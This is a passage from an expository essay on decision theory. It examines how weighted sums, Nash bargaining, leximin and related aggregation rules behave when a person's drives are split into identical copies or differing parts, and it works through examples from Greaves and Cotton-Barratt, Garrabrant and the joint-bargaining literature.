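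However, people may endorse part of a drive while rejecting the whole. Suppose a person gives gambling a multiplier of 0, so it has no weight. Its measured weight of 0.7 consists of 0.4 for the thrill of betting and 0.3 for unwinding after work. When asked about each part separately, the person gives the thrill a multiplier of 0 and the unwinding 0.5. Gambling now has a weight of 0.15, which is 1/3 of the total when rest has 0.2 and achievement has 0.1. To avoid this inconsistency, the multiplier for the whole drive has to be the average of the multipliers for its parts, weighted by their measured shares. Here that average is about 0.21, so the person who said 0 has to change one of the answers.

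## Which aggregation rules are unaffected by identical copies

The effect of dividing achievement's weight of 1/2 between career and recognition depends on the rule that uses the weights, whatever the reason for the original weight. Clone splits are the easiest test, because career and recognition have identical preferences and the person hasn't changed. A rule that fails this test can't be split-invariant in general.

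### Rules that add across drives

The weighted sum passes in one line. Let u be the utility function that the two copies share, and w₁ and w₂ their weights. Together they contribute

$$w_1 u + w_2 u = (w_1 + w_2)\,u$$

which is what the undivided drive contributed. The weights don't have to be equal, so 0.4 and 0.1 work as well as 1/4 and 1/4.

Both copies must use the same scale. If career is scored from 0 to 1 and recognition from 0 to 2, their preferences are still identical, but with weights of 1/4 each, their combined contribution rises from t/2 to 3t/4. Scoring every drive 0 at its worst available outcome and 1 at its best prevents this.

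For weighted Nash bargaining the exponents add:

$$(u-d)^{w_1} \times (u-d)^{w_2} = (u-d)^{w_1+w_2}$$

This is the step behind the remark by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt that their rule satisfies "clone independence". With equal weight for every name on the list, naming achievement twice moved its share of the free time from 1/2 to 2/3. With divided weights and the anti-utopia point, the person maximizes

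$$t^{1/4} \times t^{1/4} \times (1-t)^{1/2} = t^{1/2}(1-t)^{1/2}$$

and the maximum is back at t = 1/2.

The derivation requires the copies to share one disagreement value d. Suppose someone estimates separately what each drive could get by wrecking the plan, and gets 0.2 for career and 0 for recognition. The best t is then about 0.56, whereas it would be 0.6 if both values were 0.2 and 0.5 if both were 0. Two drives with the same utility function assign the same value to any given outcome, so the two estimates must describe different outcomes, and the person has to settle on one. The random dictator point also passes if each drive's chance in the lottery equals its weight, because the copies' chances add up to achievement's original chance.

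Many other rules pass the clone test for the same reason. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing the weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, whereas the weighted sum averages the utilities themselves. Clones also make no difference to any other rule that applies one function, such as the square root, to every drive's gain, multiplies by the weight and adds. The test is therefore fairly easy to pass, and we can't use it to choose among these rules.

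Weighted voting is also unaffected by identical copies. If achievement is split into career and recognition, which share its weight and always vote alike, each option gets the same total weight as before, so the same option wins. Power indices can still change, but they measure each voter's influence rather than the result. In a weighted lottery over the drives' favourite options, the copies' chances likewise add up to the original drive's chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't define the lottery for a drive with several equally good favourites, and any rule for that case must make both copies break the tie alike to keep the lottery unaffected by copies.

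### Weight as a number of equal copies

Nash derived his original, unweighted rule from four conditions. First, no available option may be better for both parties than the chosen one. Second, changing the zero or unit of a party's utility must not change which option is chosen. Third, if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they must get the same utility. Fourth, removing losing options must not change the winner, a condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

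Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, asked which rules remain when the requirement of equal treatment is dropped and the others are kept. These include the weighted rules. Kalai also showed that the unequal rules are exactly those that arise when equal bargainers play the symmetric game in several copies, which is surprising if one thinks of weighting and counting as opposites.

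Weights of 0.6 for achievement and 0.4 for rest give the same result as three copies of achievement and two of rest, all equally weighted. The copies maximize t³(1 − t)², where t is achievement's share. The fifth root of this is t^0.6 × (1 − t)^0.4, so both expressions are maximized at t = 0.6. Weights that can't be written as fractions can be approximated as closely as we like with more copies.

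A measure can be read as a count of equal-sized units. If each unit is 0.2, splitting achievement into career at 0.4 and recognition at 0.2 relabels two of its three units as career and the third as recognition, without adding any. The mistake in counting drives was to treat each name as one unit. The theorem does not establish what makes a unit of career the same size as a unit of rest.

Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, give the size of a weight a more concrete meaning by using it to set a party's chance of being chosen in a random dictator lottery. They require the bargain to be at least as good for each party as this lottery. Only the Nash rule with those weights satisfies both this requirement and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

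The proof starts with options that trade off along a straight line, as hours of work and rest do here. The lottery's expected result lies on that line, and no other point is at least as good for both drives. When the options form a curve, the proof uses the straight line that touches the curve at the weighted Nash point. The region under this line contains all the real options and some extra ones, and its lottery result is the Nash point. Removing the extra options can't change the winner.

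Another interpretation comes from models, surveyed by Anbarci and Sun, in which chance picks who makes the next offer and negotiations may collapse after a rejection. As the risk of collapse shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash bargain, with each party's weight equal to its chance of making the offer. If career and recognition each had a chance of 1/4, together they would make offers on behalf of achievement exactly as often as before.

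### The same effect among people

Three people must agree on how to divide a dollar, or they get nothing. If they value money in proportion to the amount, the equal Nash rule gives each of them a third. If two of them appoint a single negotiator, the rule applies to two parties and gives each party half. The two partners split their half, so joining forces reduces each partner's share from a third of the dollar to a quarter.

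Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox and credit it to John Harsanyi. Two parties merge into one, the reverse of the achievement example, in which one party split into two.

In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai works through a version in which the two partners' utility is the square root of the money they receive and the third person's is the money itself. The partners get a quarter of the dollar each if they bargain separately, but only a third between them if they are represented as one. Giving their negotiator the weight of two people restores their combined half. The square root of their joint share is then squared, so the product to be maximized is the third person's money times the pair's money, which is largest when each side gets half.

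*Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* (Chae and Heidhues, 2001) develops a bargaining solution in which a coalition acts as a single player with preferences built from its members'. It finds that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members when any deal requires everyone's agreement, though it can in other situations. According to *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005), Chae and Heidhues attribute the paradox to members giving up several "rights to talk" for one, which helps the outsiders.

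Vidal-Puga tested the explanation by changing a bargaining procedure so that a coalition's proposal is chosen with a probability proportional to its size. In one version of a three-person example, two players could expect about 1.135 each on their own. Joining forces reduced this to 1.125 when the coalition counted as one bargainer out of two, but raised it to 1.167 when it counted as two out of three, which removed the paradox at least in that example.

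A rule can also fall between counting groups and counting members. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of rules in which a group's power is proportional to its number of members raised to an exponent α ≥ 0. If achievement has two names and rest has one, achievement gets half the time when α = 0, about 59% when α = 1/2, and two thirds when α = 1. Only α = 0 makes the number of names irrelevant, and it requires someone to have grouped the names correctly.

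Imai objects that a coalition's members could sign a contract to share the proceeds and keep bargaining as individuals, instead of sending one negotiator. Imai and Watanabe had earlier found that such coalitions do not affect how a dollar is divided if everyone values money in proportion to the amount. With other utilities, the contract can change how hard the members bargain.

### Rules that compare drives one by one

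Some rules are unaffected by identical copies even without weights. Maximin, for example, picks the option that makes the worst-off drive as well off as possible. If two drives have satisfaction levels t and 1 − t, the lower level is highest at t = 1/2, and adding a copy of either drive doesn't change that. But maximin also ignores the drives' sizes, so someone who thinks achievement deserves a weight of 0.6 and rest 0.4 can't include those weights in the rule.

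The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get without leaving anyone below the disagreement point. The rule addresses an old worry about Nash's condition on irrelevant alternatives, which is that a party's best possible result may need to affect the bargain even if nobody chooses it, because it sets the party's aspirations. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace this worry to Luce and Raiffa. Two copies of a drive have the same best result and the same disagreement value, so the second copy adds no new requirement.

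Whether copies affect a rule depends on what counts as a copy. According to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), Kalai noticed that a player can often gain under the Nash rule by pretending to be two independent agents, and that giving players gains in proportion to their maximum possible gains prevents this. The paper objects that Kalai's notion of replication restricts the agents too much and would suit only a state-controlled economy. If a player may divide the payoff among its agents, the proportional rule no longer prevents players from gaining this way.

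When career and recognition are clones, an hour of work satisfies both in full. If each instead needs its own hours, an hour spent on one is lost to the other. Three drives then compete for the same stock of time. Each could at best have all of it, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each a third, so achievement's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But career and recognition are no longer clones in this case, because they have different preferences about how the time is spent.

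Leximin, a refinement of maximin, is affected by identical copies. It compares the worst-off drives first and, if they tie, the second worst-off, and so on. Suppose one option gives the first drive 1 and the second drive 3, while another gives them 2 and 1. The worst-off drives tie at 1, so leximin picks the first option because its second worst-off drive gets 3 rather than 2. If the first drive is copied, leximin picks the second option, because the second worst-off drive now gets 2 there and only 1 under the first option.

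The lowest utility is 1 under both options, so the second-lowest decides, and the first option wins by 3 to 2. If the first drive is listed twice, the utilities from lowest to highest become 1, 1, 3 for the first option and 1, 2, 2 for the second. The second-lowest utility still decides, but the second option now wins by 2 to 1.

Leximin is unaffected by identical copies if it treats each drive's weight as a width. For each option, the rule orders the drives' utilities from lowest to highest and gives each drive an interval as long as its weight. It then compares the two options at the first point where their utilities differ. With weights of 1/2 each, the original comparison gives the same result as before. If the first drive's two copies have weights of 1/4 each, their intervals sit next to each other at the same utility and together form the drive's original interval.

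Dividing a drive's weight among its copies can also make a rule sensitive to copying. One example is a rule that divides each drive's utility by its weight and chooses the option that makes the lowest result as high as possible. This is a natural way to bring weights into maximin, since a heavier drive then gets more. Suppose achievement's share is t and rest's is 1 − t. When each drive has weight 1/2, the rule equalizes t/(1/2) and (1 − t)/(1/2), so t = 1/2. When achievement is split into two copies of weight 1/4 each, the rule equalizes t/(1/4) and (1 − t)/(1/2), so 4t = 2(1 − t) and achievement's share falls to 1/3.

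This happens because each copy of the achievement drive has half the original's weight but still benefits from every hour of work. The rule therefore counts each copy as twice as well provided for as the original, and moves time to rest. If both copies had kept the full weight of 1/2, the answer would not have changed.

The same problem can arise in weighted versions of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule that divide by the weight. In *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Gerchak (2015) analyzes an unequal version of this rule alongside the weighted Nash rule and says that the implications of unequal bargaining rules in general are "not well understood".

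Multiplying by the weight doesn't solve the problem either. The lower of t/2 and (1 − t)/2 is again highest at t = 1/2, but after the split, the lower of t/4 and (1 − t)/2 is highest at t = 2/3, so the answer moves in the other direction.

Winner-take-all bidding fails in the same way. If achievement bids 3 and rest bids 2, achievement wins. If achievement is split into career and recognition, which bid 1.5 each, rest wins, although the two bids still total 3. Pooling the two bids or letting each copy bid 3 would restore the original result. W-learning has this weakness when its designer halves the rewards of cloned drives.

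If a rule sums across drives, a copy at full weight changes the total, so the copies have to split the original weight. A rule that takes only the lowest or highest entry is unaffected by an identical copy at full weight, and splitting the weight would itself introduce a difference.

| Rule | Copies share the weight | Each copy keeps the full weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | No change | Can change |
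| Weighted Nash bargaining, shared disagreement value | No change | Can change |
| Weighted vote, or lottery over favourites | No change | Can change |
| Plain maximin and Kalai-Smorodinsky | No change (uses no weights) | No change (uses no weights) |
| Plain leximin | Can change (uses no weights) | Can change (uses no weights) |
| Leximin with weights as widths | No change | Can change |
| Maximin on utility divided by weight | Can change | No change |
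| Highest single bid | Can change | No change |

### Dividing $100

The weighted sum and the weighted Nash product both pass the clone test, but they lead to very different choices. Suppose a person has $100 to divide between an evening course, which serves achievement, and a few days by the sea, which serve rest. Each drive's utility equals the dollars spent on it, and achievement has weight 0.6.

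If achievement gets *a* of the 100 dollars, the weighted sum is 0.6*a* + 0.4(100 − *a*), or 40 + 0.2*a*, which is largest when achievement gets everything. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, achievement still gets everything, and with 0.49 and 0.51 it gets nothing. At equal weights every division scores 50, so the rule ranks them all equally.

If both drives start from zero, the Nash product is a^0.6 × (100 − a)^0.4, which is largest when the course gets $60. As with free time, each drive's share equals its weight, so a small change in the weights moves only a little money, which is an advantage when the weights are rough estimates.

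A defender of the sum can answer that money usually brings diminishing returns. If each drive's utility is the square root of its dollars, maximizing the weighted sum gives the course about $69 and the sea $31. The Nash product still gives $60 and $40, because the square roots halve both exponents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept this answer where returns do diminish, but add that people often want to divide a donation even when the good it does is arguably proportional to the money. In those cases, the sum gives no reason to prefer a compromise to both extremes.

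### The independence axiom

The most serious theoretical complaint about the Nash product is that it conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. One of that theory's axioms, independence, concerns mixtures of gambles. If you like one gamble at least as much as another, you should still do so after someone mixes the same third gamble into both with the same probability. (In spite of the name, it is not Nash's condition on irrelevant alternatives.)

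The Nash product conflicts with independence even in the $100 example. With equal weights, giving all the money to the course and giving it all to the sea both score zero, so they tie. Independence then requires a coin toss between them to tie with both. But the toss gives each drive an expected $50, so the Nash product ranks it far above either.

Harsanyi strengthened the complaint in the 1950s. He proved that if the members of a group and the group itself all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Applied to one person, the theorem means that any rule other than a weighted sum must violate one of these assumptions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash rule violates independence, but they do not count this as an objection in itself, because any real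 alternative to maximizing expected choiceworthiness will violate some axiom of expected utility.

Violating the axiom might still be bad for the person. Suppose achievement and rest have equal weight and start from zero. A weekend of work gives achievement 5 and rest 1, and a weekend at the beach gives achievement 1 and rest 4. The products are 5 and 4, so the person should work. Then the person learns of an 80% chance of being invited to a conference, which would give achievement 10 and rest 1, and needs a plan in case the invitation doesn't come.

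| Plan if there is no invitation | Achievement expects | Rest expects | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Beach | 8.2 | 1.6 | 13.12 |

The rule now ranks the beach above work as the fallback. If the invitation doesn't come, only work and the beach are left, and someone who recalculated would find work ranked first. They might then pay to cancel the beach booking they had just made. Critics see this as a sign of irrationality. The weighted sum avoids it because work scores 6 and the beach 5 whether or not a conference was ever possible.

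Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom and thinks the critics have misread such cases. His own example, a married couple choosing a city, has the same structure. The person made a plan that was fair to both drives across all the possible outcomes. It gave achievement an 80% chance of a large gain and, in return, gave rest the remaining 20%. When the invitation doesn't come, the person doesn't want to switch and so won't pay to. Recalculating from that moment, as though the conference had never been possible, would take away the share the plan gave to rest.

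Keeping to the plan is a good answer to the objection about losing money, because a person who does so never pays the fee. It is a weaker answer where the drive for achievement is concerned, because the person spends the weekend at the beach on account of a conference that someone else is attending. Two people can write a contract to cover this, but a person alone on Saturday morning has only a resolution, and Ainslie's work on willpower gives reasons to expect that some such resolutions will break.

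The reply also requires the person to plan on a large scale, since fairness now depends on everything that could have happened. A case that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use against the Nash rule shows how much the choice of scale matters. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She gives equal credence to two moral theories. According to the first, it matters a great deal where the money goes, and killing one person is slightly better than letting two die. According to the second, it matters a great deal that she does not kill, and giving the money to homeless people is slightly better.

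If she takes the decisions separately, each is a simple conflict, and the Nash rule, measuring gains from each theory's worst available outcome, tells her to toss a fair coin both times. On Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers, which run from −10 to 10, the two tosses give each theory an expected utility of 0. If she takes the decisions together, the rule tells her to kill nobody and fund the work on extinction, which gives each theory a utility of 9.

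The weighted sum gives that compromise either way, provided that the theories have a common unit, because each large preference outweighs the small one opposed to it. For a person dividing time between achievement and rest, the equivalent mistake would be to bargain over each evening separately, when Sundays matter most for rest and the week before a deadline matters most for achievement. Bargaining over the whole month would avoid this. But no one can bargain over a whole life at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a usable rule should give much the same answer for any reasonable way of dividing it up.

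## What happens when a drive splits into parts that differ

Listing a drive twice, with half its weight on each copy, doesn't change the weighted Nash answer. If the two halves have different preferences, the answer can change a lot, even though their weights still add up to the original. Garrabrant (2022) works through such a case in *Geometric Rationality* and concludes that the answer should change.

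### Five worlds and two buttons

A person wants to save the world and to play video games. The first drive has weight 2/3 and the second has weight 1/3 (Garrabrant calls this weight power). The person could turn out to live in any of five worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and plans for all of them in advance. Every world has two buttons. One gives the person some gaming, and the other has a tiny chance of saving the world. That chance is proportional to the world's number, so it is five times as high in world 5 as in world 1.

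Let p₁ to p₅ be the shares of time that go to saving the world in each case. If the five worlds count equally, the two drives have utilities

$$S = p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5 \qquad G = 5 - p_1 - p_2 - p_3 - p_4 - p_5$$

and the Nash rule, starting from zero for both, maximizes S^(2/3) × G^(1/3). The best plan is to play games all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in worlds 3, 4 and 5, which gives S = 12 and G = 2. To check this, cube the product to get S²G and take its logarithm. Moving a little time towards saving the world in world i then changes the score at the rate 2i/12 − 1/2, or (i − 3)/6. That is negative in worlds 1 and 2 and zero in world 3. It is positive in worlds 4 and 5, but there the person has no gaming time left to move.

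Garrabrant thinks this plan treats the wish to play games unfairly. Someone who wants to save the world may care equally about every world they might have been in. The wish to play games is usually about this one, and hours of play in some other world do nothing for it. Garrabrant therefore replaces the single gaming drive with five, one per world, each with weight 1/15 and utility 1 − pᵢ. Raised to the fifteenth power, the Nash product is now

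$$S^{10}\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_4)(1-p_5)$$

and the best share of time for saving the world in world i is (i − 1)/i, which gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5.

To prove this, we can multiply the five gaming factors by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 without changing which plan wins. The product then has fifteen factors, ten of them equal to S, and all fifteen always add up to 150. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so the best plan makes each factor 10, as the shares above do.

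Gaming has a total weight of 1/3 under both descriptions, but the average share of time for saving the world falls from 60% to about 54%. S falls from 12 to 10, so the person gives up a sixth of their chance of success.

### What the parts have to add up to

A weighted sum ignores a split if the parts together contribute what the whole did. If the whole has weight w and utility u, the condition is

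$$w\,u = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \cdots + w_mu_m$$

for every option, give or take a constant. When the parts' weights add up to w, this makes the whole's utility the weighted average of theirs.

The gaming drives meet this condition. When every drive is scored from 0 at its worst plan to 1 at its best, saving the world has utility S/15 and the single gaming drive has utility G/5. Gaming then contributes G/15 to the sum. The five separate drives also run from 0 to 1, and at weight 1/15 each they contribute the same G/15. Either way, moving time towards saving the world in world i changes the total at the rate (2i − 3)/45, so the person plays games in world 1 and works on saving the world in the other four.

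The Nash product needs something else. The parts' factors have to multiply to the whole's factor, up to a constant, and taking the w-th root gives

$$u - d = (u_1-d_1)^{w_1/w} \times \cdots \times (u_m-d_m)^{w_m/w}$$

The whole drive's gain must be the weighted geometric mean of its parts' gains, but in the five worlds it is their ordinary average. Under the first plan, the gaming drives get 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which have an average of 2/5 but a geometric mean of zero. So the plan that wins under one description gets the lowest possible score under the other.

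Some drives might come close to the geometric condition. Perhaps achievement is worth little to someone unless they have both a career and some recognition for it, so that its gain is the square root of the product of career's gain and recognition's gain. But the condition can fail for gambles. Suppose a coin toss gives career 1 and recognition 0, or the reverse. Each part's expected gain is 1/2, so the geometric mean of the expected gains is also 1/2, but achievement gains 0 however the coin lands. If the options include all such lotteries, as they do in the model of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the condition can hold for every option only when the parts' gains are proportional to each other, which makes the parts clones.

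Building the whole out of its parts doesn't avoid the problem either. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* considers two societies whose members already make decisions by Nash bargaining, and which then bargain with each other. Each society's score is the product of its members' scores, and its disagreement value is what that product would be without the deal. Suppose a deal with the drive for rest would raise career from 0.4 to 0.9 and recognition from 0.1 to 0.4. If career and recognition count as one group with equal weights, the group's score rises from √0.04 = 0.2 to √0.36 = 0.6, a gain of 0.4. If they count separately, they gain 0.5 and 0.3, whose geometric mean is about 0.39. The two figures always agree if every disagreement value is zero, but otherwise they usually differ.

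### Whether the change is a mistake

Garrabrant says the error was in the first description, which combined five wishes even though a gain in one does not offset a loss in another. With a single gaming drive, an extra hour in world 1 fully makes up for an hour lost in world 5. But the person in world 5 never gets the extra hour. Garrabrant reports that if he considered only his wish to play, and did not yet know which world he was in, he would choose fewer hours spread evenly across the worlds rather than more hours concentrated in a few.

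The case is different when the parts can compensate each other. When bargainers can transfer value between themselves, *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* favors maximizing the total surplus and then dividing it fairly. If gaming in world 1 could somehow make up for its absence in world 5, only the total would matter, and the single drive would describe the person correctly.

One could object that a taste for even spreading doesn't prove there are five drives, since a single drive of weight 1/3 whose utility is the geometric mean of the five gaming shares leads to exactly the same plan. On this reading, we first described the drive's preferences wrongly and then corrected them, without splitting anything. That seems fair, and it makes the change look less like a defect in the Nash rule. It also means that the rule is only as reliable as our answer to a psychological question, namely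 which losses a drive accepts in exchange for gains elsewhere. For gaming, the evidence is one person's introspection and his guess that others are similar.

The question matters just as much for the wish to save the world. If that drive is also about this world, it splits into five drives, each of weight 2/15, with utilities p₁, 2p₂ and so on up to 5p₅. Units have no effect on the Nash rule, so the multipliers 1 to 5 drop out and the advantage of working in world 5 disappears.

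| How the drives are listed | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for saving, one for gaming | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One for saving, five for gaming | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Five for saving, one or five for gaming | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each entry is the share of time for saving the world, and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 in every row. Fixing a drive's total weight settles rather little about how to divide the time. Someone in world 5 should give the game none, a fifth or a third of their time, depending on which wishes extend beyond the world they are in.

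An ordinary drive, such as the one for rest, can also be split by day. A person who treats rest as one drive for the whole week could work through the three most productive evenings and take the other two off. If each evening's wish for rest is a separate drive, every evening must include some rest, because a single zero makes the product zero. Real tiredness probably falls between these two cases, since sleeping well on Monday helps on Tuesday.

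### Scales that change with the split

The weighted sum looked safe in the five worlds only because the gaming drives happened to suit the normalization. Splitting the wish to save the world changes the result. The part for world i has utility i × pᵢ, which runs from 0 to i. Rescoring each part from 0 to 1 removes the multiplier i, and at weight 2/15 each part outweighs the 1/15 for gaming in its world. The person now works all the time in all five worlds, including world 1, where they would play games if the drives were unsplit.

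Here the whole drive has a range of 15, and its parts have ranges of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Dividing the weight of 2/3 among the parts in proportion to their ranges restores the original scores exactly.

No such division exists when the parts conflict. Suppose someone can spend Saturday on private consulting, on a public lecture or at home. The drive for achievement has two parts, career and recognition, and its score is the sum of theirs. Career gets 4 points from consulting, recognition gets 3 from the lecture, and neither gets any from the other options. Achievement has weight 0.6. The drive for rest has weight 0.4 and is satisfied only by staying home.

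| Option | Achievement as one drive | Career and recognition rescored, 0.3 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consulting | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Lecture | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Home | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the parts are rescored from 0 to 1, the person goes home. Reproducing the first column would require a weight of 0.6 for career and 0.45 for recognition. These add up to 1.05, but achievement had a weight of only 0.6.

This happens because the range of a sum can't exceed the sum of the ranges, and the two are equal only if some option is best for every part and some option is worst for every part. So whenever the parts disagree about the best or the worst option, restoring the old scores takes more weight than the whole had. Measuring spread by standard deviation, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention as an alternative to the range, has the same effect. If two parts have equal spread and their scores are uncorrelated,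 dividing the whole's weight equally between them leaves them with about 71% of its former influence. Keeping the total weight the same therefore gives a split drive less influence than it deserves, whereas weighting by count gave it more because each part was counted separately.

The remedy is to keep the parts on the original drive's scale. If each part has a weight of 0.3, career should score 8/4 = 2 for consulting and recognition should score 6/4 = 1.5 for the lecture, which restores the original totals. But the parts then break the 0-to-1 convention that every other drive follows, and someone has to decide to normalize achievement rather than career.

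The range also depends on which options are on the list. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker called Abdullah is torn between counting all animals and counting only humans. He has four proposals:

| Proposal | Counting all animals | Counting only humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

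With equal credences and scores normalized by range, disease eradication wins among the first three proposals. Adding the rat research, which is not a serious contender, widens the all-animals theory's range from 10 to 70. The theory's normalized differences between the other three proposals then shrink to a seventh of their size, and cash transfers win.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the range only over options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes any option that another one beats for somebody without being worse for anybody. This excludes the rat research. For drives, however, the frontier depends on the split. When achievement is one drive, consulting satisfies it better than the lecture does and satisfies rest equally well, so the lecture is off the frontier. When recognition is listed as a separate drive, the lecture satisfies it best and so returns to the frontier.

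### Pooling without a common range

Logarithmic pooling, which Lee and colleagues use to combine agents modelled as probability distributions, gets round the problem of ranges. The pooled probability of an outcome o is

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_1(o)^{\beta_1} \times P_2(o)^{\beta_2} \times \cdots \times P_n(o)^{\beta_n}$$

where β₁ to βₙ are the weights and Z does the rescaling.

Lee and colleagues call a split compatible if the parts' weights add up to the whole's weight and the parts pool to the whole's distribution when each part's exponent is its share of that weight. They prove that a compatible split leaves the overall pool unchanged. The proof substitutes the parts' product for the whole's factor and collects the exponents. Since the logarithms of the probabilities act as utilities, compatibility is the same condition as the weighted sum's, and it covers parts that differ as well as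 clones.

Rescaling causes no trouble here because it adds the same number to every logarithm, which shifts the zero of a drive's utility but doesn't change the unit. The unit depends on how sharply the distribution peaks. A drive with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 for two outcomes prefers the first by three doublings, and a drive with 0.5 and 0.25 prefers it by one, so at equal weights the first drive pulls three times as hard. Whoever writes down the distributions therefore decides how strong the drives are before setting any weights.

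Lee and colleagues also ask whether an agent benefits from joining a group. They compare its expected log probability under the pool with the same quantity under its own distribution:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o) - \sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o)$$

A positive value means that the pool's outcomes suit the agent better, on average, than those the agent would produce alone. A whole can provably gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses.

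Suppose a person could spend the month on an app, an essay or a talk. Achievement gives these probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a wish for money gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Pooling the two drives at equal weights gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Now suppose achievement's weight is split equally between career and recognition, which have the distributions below. The split is compatible, so the pool stays the same. The last three columns use logarithms to base 2.

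| Drive | App, essay, talk | Alone | In the pool | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Achievement | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.50 | −1.33 | +0.17 |
| Career | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.92 | −1.32 | −0.40 |
| Recognition | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | −1.52 | −1.99 | −0.47 |

Achievement gains even though both of its parts lose. Alone, it would choose the app only half the time, so a pool that chooses the app two times in three is an improvement. Career would have chosen the app more than two times in three, and recognition much less often.

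A group can contain a part that loses even when every listed member gains, so whether an arrangement benefits everyone depends on how finely the members are listed. But Lee and colleagues find that clones always gain or lose exactly what the whole does, and that if the whole gains, parts that differ from it only slightly gain too.

The size of these gains depends on the model's assumption that an agent acting alone draws outcomes at random from its own distribution, so achievement alone would build the app only half the time. This assumption fits some drives badly. If a drive always chose its favorite outcome when it had control, no pool could make it better off.

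Even so, the theorem reveals a conflict that doesn't depend on that assumption. Under the Nash rule, an option that benefits achievement but leaves recognition below its disagreement point is eligible while achievement is listed as one drive, but not once recognition is listed separately. A rule that protects every listed drive from loss must therefore change its answer after some splits. Logarithmic pooling keeps the same answer but lets recognition lose. That is a real drawback for someone who worries that a drive that loses out will wreck the plan, because recognition can cause trouble even when it isn't listed.

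### One decision or several

How a person groups decisions can matter as much as how they group drives. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt showed this with Jenny's two moral choices. The five worlds can serve as another example if each world is treated as one decision.

If the person bargains over each world separately, the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the drive to save the world 2/3 of the time in each, so S is 10 and total gaming is 5/3. Bargaining over all five worlds together, with a single gaming drive, raises S to 12 and total gaming to 2. Both drives gain, so the person has good reason to prefer the joint bargain.

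With five gaming drives that is no longer true. The joint plan leaves S at 10, the same as separate bargains would. The gaming drives in worlds 1 and 2 do better than they would separately, but the one in world 4 drops from 1/3 of the time to 1/4, and the one in world 5 drops to 1/5. If the separate bargains were the disagreement point, those two would block the plan. Garrabrant concedes that one could argue for more gaming than his plan allows, because the parts of the person in other worlds aren't present to enforce the deal. Separate bargains would mean more gaming in worlds 4 and 5 but less in worlds 1 and 2.

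A weighted sum avoids the difficulty only if it uses one scale for all the decisions. Normalizing separately in each world sets 2/3 against 1/3 in every choice, so the person works in every world. With one scale for all five decisions, they play games in world 1.

In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, the economists Chae and Heidhues show a related effect among firms. When two players on the same side of two independent markets integrate, their bargaining power can increase, even though each market has its own separate negotiation. Their leading example is cable operators negotiating with broadcasters. Unlike a merger between cable operators, which is a real event with a date, treating the wish for rest on weekdays and the wish for rest at weekends as one drive may be only a choice of words.

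One way to make the grouping of decisions irrelevant is to split every drive by decision, giving each decision the same total weight and the same ratio between the drives. The Nash product then factors into a separate product for each decision, so maximizing them together or one at a time gives the same result. That is why the last row of the five-worlds table matches the separate bargains. But no drive can then accept a loss in one decision for a gain in another, so a person couldn't work late before a deadline and make up for it by sleeping through Sunday.

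## Whether weights can be read from behavior without circularity

Garrabrant stipulated the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 in his example of the five worlds. For a real person, somebody has to estimate the weights, and the obvious evidence is what the person does. But if an observer sees someone spend 60% of their free time on achievement, infers a weight of 0.6 and recommends spending 60% of it on achievement, the recommendation only repeats the observation.

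### The motive that prevails

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid raised this problem in *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788) against writers who held that the strongest of several conflicting motives always prevails. He asked how anyone could tell which motive was the strongest. Motives of the same kind are easy to compare, since a large bribe tempts people more than a small one, but money and fame have no common measure. If "strongest" means only "the one that prevails", the doctrine is true only by definition.

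Reid considered a reply based on a pair of scales. When one pan drops, we infer that it holds the heavier object, and the heaviness causes the drop rather than being another name for it. A motive's strength may likewise be whatever causes it to prevail. Reid answered that this assumes motives are the only causes of action, which was the point in dispute. He compared conflicting motives to opposing lawyers. A verdict for one side doesn't prove that its lawyer argued more powerfully, because the judge made the decision.

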